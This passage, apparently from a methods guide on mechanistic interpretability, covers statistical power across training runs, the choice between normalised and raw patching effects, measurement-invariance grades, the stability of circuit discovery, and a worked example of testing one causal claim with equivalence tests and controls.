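Here τ is the standard deviation between runs, and k is about 8.6 for 80% power and 13 for 95%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. After a correction for small samples, the comparison of training methods needed 12 runs per method for 80% power. That figure is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% range of 4 to 3,542 runs, because four runs are too few to estimate τ precisely. Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five runs even if the formula gives fewer.

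More prompts cannot replace more training runs. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with large variation between runs, 95% intervals that accounted only for variation between test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs were averaged. Such an interval is still valid for comparing two particular networks. Prompts are therefore the right unit of observation for a change of layer within one network, but a claim about networks in general requires a sample of networks.

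A study that finds no difference should also report how small a difference it could have detected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for common and rare words, they had 80% power to detect an advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, so they could have missed a smaller specialization.

### Which quantity should agree

Two effects can agree on one scale and disagree on another. The table shows the same patch in three hypothetical models:

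| Model | Gap between clean and corrupted logit difference | Recovered by the patch | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |

A and B agree on the normalised effect, and A and C agree in raw logits. If all of B's logits are half as large as A's, normalising correctly removes a difference unrelated to the mechanism. But if C has the same mechanism as A plus a second route that accounts for the other 7 logits, normalising hides the agreement between A and C. Reporting both scales and the gap lets readers see when agreement depends on the scale. For a change of layer or unit within one model, the gap on a given prompt stays the same, so the choice of scale matters less.

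Normalising is unreliable when the gap is close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured unfaithfulness, the distance of a circuit's faithfulness score from 1. For one sentence, it rose from 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit to around 80 with a larger one. Extreme scores generally occurred where the full model's effect was tiny, while the unnormalised error tended to be smaller there. Dividing the average recovery by the average gap avoids giving such prompts enormous weight. If a model barely performs the task, however, every patch has a small raw effect, so the effects all seem to agree.

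Comparing rank order is useful when scales are not comparable, for example to test whether the same heads matter most in two models, but it ignores the size of the differences. Agreement in sign is even weaker evidence, because two unrelated effects have the same sign half the time if positive and negative are equally likely.

A dose-response curve, which shows the output at several strengths of the intervention, contains more information than a measurement at one strength. Suppose two patches both recover 0.6 at full strength, but at half strength one recovers 0.3 and the other 0.05. The later layers respond gradually to the first patch and only above a threshold to the second. To show that two curves agree, the researcher can require equivalence at every strength tested.

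### Grades of agreement

Psychologists have a similar problem when they give a questionnaire to two groups of people and want to know whether the answers mean the same in both. They model each answer as:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes three levels of agreement, each of which includes the one before:

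- Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the same traits in both groups.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a one-unit increase in the trait then has the same meaning in each group, so researchers can compare how traits relate to one another.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal as well. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* notes that researchers need this level to compare the groups' average traits.

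*Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* found metric but not scalar invariance between questionnaires given to Turkish and English speakers. Correlations could therefore be compared between the groups, but average scores could be compared only with caution.

The same levels can grade agreement between mechanisms. The dose λ of an intervention takes the place of the trait, and the logit difference takes the place of the answer. As before, λ is 1 for the activation's own value and −1 for its value on the other prompt. Suppose three models respond as follows:

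A: 1 + 1.5λ

B: 0 + 1.5λ

C: 1 + 0.5λ

A and B have metric agreement, because the same change in dose has the same effect in both, although B favours the right answer less than A at every dose. A and C have only configural agreement, because the corresponding part has an effect in both but the size of the effect differs. A claim about a causal effect usually needs metric agreement. Requiring equal intercepts as well would reject B for a reason unrelated to the patched component.

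Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* applies these levels to faithfulness scores and treats a rank correlation above 0.9 between two settings as strong invariance. This criterion is too weak. If three circuits score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one task and 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 on another, the rank correlation is 1, but the gaps between scores are equal on the first task and unequal on the second. The guide's separate check of absolute scores is therefore essential.

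### How much circuits vary between searches

Comparing circuits adds another source of variation, because a small change in an edge's score can move the edge across the cut-off for inclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With EAP, a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

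They then used EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, to find circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. To imitate the effect of limited data, they resampled each original dataset 100 times with replacement. The average similarity between circuits, again measured by shared edges, was 0.561 for the resampled datasets, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling may have changed the circuits more because each resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original examples. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average similarity of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

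Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In one Llama model, the similarity to a central reference circuit fell to 0.086 on a task about years and 0.071 on the task about John and Mary. From the reported circuit sizes, these correspond to 3 shared edges out of 35 and 1 out of 14. But on the task about years, six of the seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of inputs, so circuits with very different edges performed about equally well. On the task about John and Mary, all the circuits disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time, so none of them was a good explanation.

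Some of the variation has arbitrary causes. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran the search method ACDC with the same threshold and changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. This order doesn't affect what the network computes, but the circuits varied substantially. The size of the units also matters. In the protein model ESM-3, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found 180 attention heads across five searches, and 149 of them appeared in at least four. Of the 9,461 neurons found, only 3,394 did.

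Better methods and more data can reduce the variation. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher changed how EAP-IG weights its gradients, the resulting circuits were at least as similar across samples as before. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more stable as the dataset grew, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) used a method designed for stability to reach an average similarity of 0.973 across 40 random seeds. A stable result can still be wrong, because a method that always returned the same irrelevant edges would have a similarity of 1.

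Whether unstable edges matter depends on how the researcher uses them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Gemma-2 2B from two samples of examples. The circuits' edges had a similarity of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors built from the circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, because each vector averages over many features. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the search method, metric and other reasonable choices for one task in one model, and found that the circuits' behaviour also differed. These circuits were still more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 compared with 0.42.

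Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found almost no overlap between the circuits for two groups of sentence templates in GPT-2 Small, and concluded that the model uses different circuits for them. Low overlap alone cannot establish this, as we saw with the circuits for common and rare words. They also report one case where patching a circuit found on another sentence pushed the answer in the wrong direction. Repeating that test across many sentences would be stronger evidence.

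### A full test of one claim

The earlier claim that a middle-layer MLP output carries the landmark's identity, with a normalised effect of 0.6, can now serve as an example of a complete test. The researcher sets a margin of 0.10 and writes down these predictions before the experiment:

| Change | Intervention | Predicted result | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Rotate the residual stream and reorder the neurons, then repeat the patch | Same effect | Difference below 0.001 |
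| Unit | Patch a learned subspace of the MLP output | Same effect | 90% interval for the difference within ±0.10 |
| Next layer | Patch the stream at the landmark just after the MLP | Same effect or larger | Lower end of that interval above −0.10 |
| Late layer | Patch the stream at the landmark near the end of the network | No effect | 90% interval for the effect within ±0.10 |
| Model | Repeat the patch in models trained on other text | Same effect, perhaps at another layer | 90% interval for the difference within ±0.10 |

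The first criterion allows only for rounding errors. A failure would point to a mistake in the code or to a measurement that depends on the coordinates, like the one Karasan tested. The prediction for the next layer is one-sided because the stream also contains what earlier layers wrote about the landmark.

Each test needs a large enough sample. If the difference between two patches varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 325 prompts give 95% power. The claim about a change of model concerns networks in general, so the researcher compares several training runs of the original design with several runs on other text. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, this comparison needs eight runs per group. In each run, the researcher chooses the layer using one set of prompts and measures the effect on another, because the layer that looks best on one set will usually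 look slightly worse on new prompts.

The controls can be small transformers trained on invented landmarks, similar to the ones that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules. Some must memorize each landmark's city, and others must copy the city from earlier in the prompt. The researcher uses ablation to confirm that the first group relies on MLPs and the second on attention heads. The test should find two memorizing networks equivalent (the positive control) and find a difference between a memorizing network and a copying one (the negative control). The test may work in small networks but fail in a large one, so an untrained copy of the large model is a useful further control.

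**Several tests at once.** If the claim requires every test to succeed, the researcher does not need to correct for the number of tests, because a false claim is accepted only if it passes every test it should fail. However, this requirement lowers power. Four independent tests with 80% power all succeed only 41% of the time when every prediction is true, compared with 81% for tests with 95% power. The researcher does need a correction if one success out of many is enough. If a researcher tries 20 layers of another model and reports any that match, the chance of at least one false match can reach 64%. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20 keeps that chance to at most 5%, and requires a 99.5% interval for each layer instead of a 90% one.

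**A mixed result.** Suppose both controls behave as expected and the measurements are:

| Change | Result (90% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Difference of 0.000 | Passed |
| Unit | Difference of −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.02) | Equivalent |
| Next layer | Difference of 0.08 (0.03 to 0.13) | No loss |
| Late layer | Effect of 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | Equivalent to zero |
| Model | Difference of −0.22 (−0.26 to −0.18) | Different |

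Reporting this as four passes out of five would be misleading, because the coordinate check is not evidence for the mechanism and the other tests concern different parts of the claim. Those tests also share prompts and a metric, so their results are not fully independent. The claim about the original network held, but the claim that other networks show the same effect failed. The other models still have an average effect of about 0.38 at the corresponding place, which is configural agreement. The next step is to compare raw logits and dose-response curves, because these models may have the same mechanism alongside a second route, like model C in the table of gaps.

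If the subspace were the only failure, the researcher should try another way of finding it before giving up the claim about the MLP. A large effect at the late layer would contradict the predicted layer profile. If the interval for the change of model were −0.18 to 0.02, the result would be undetermined and the researcher would need more training runs. If the negative control passed as equivalent, the researcher would have to find out why before counting any of the successful equivalence tests.
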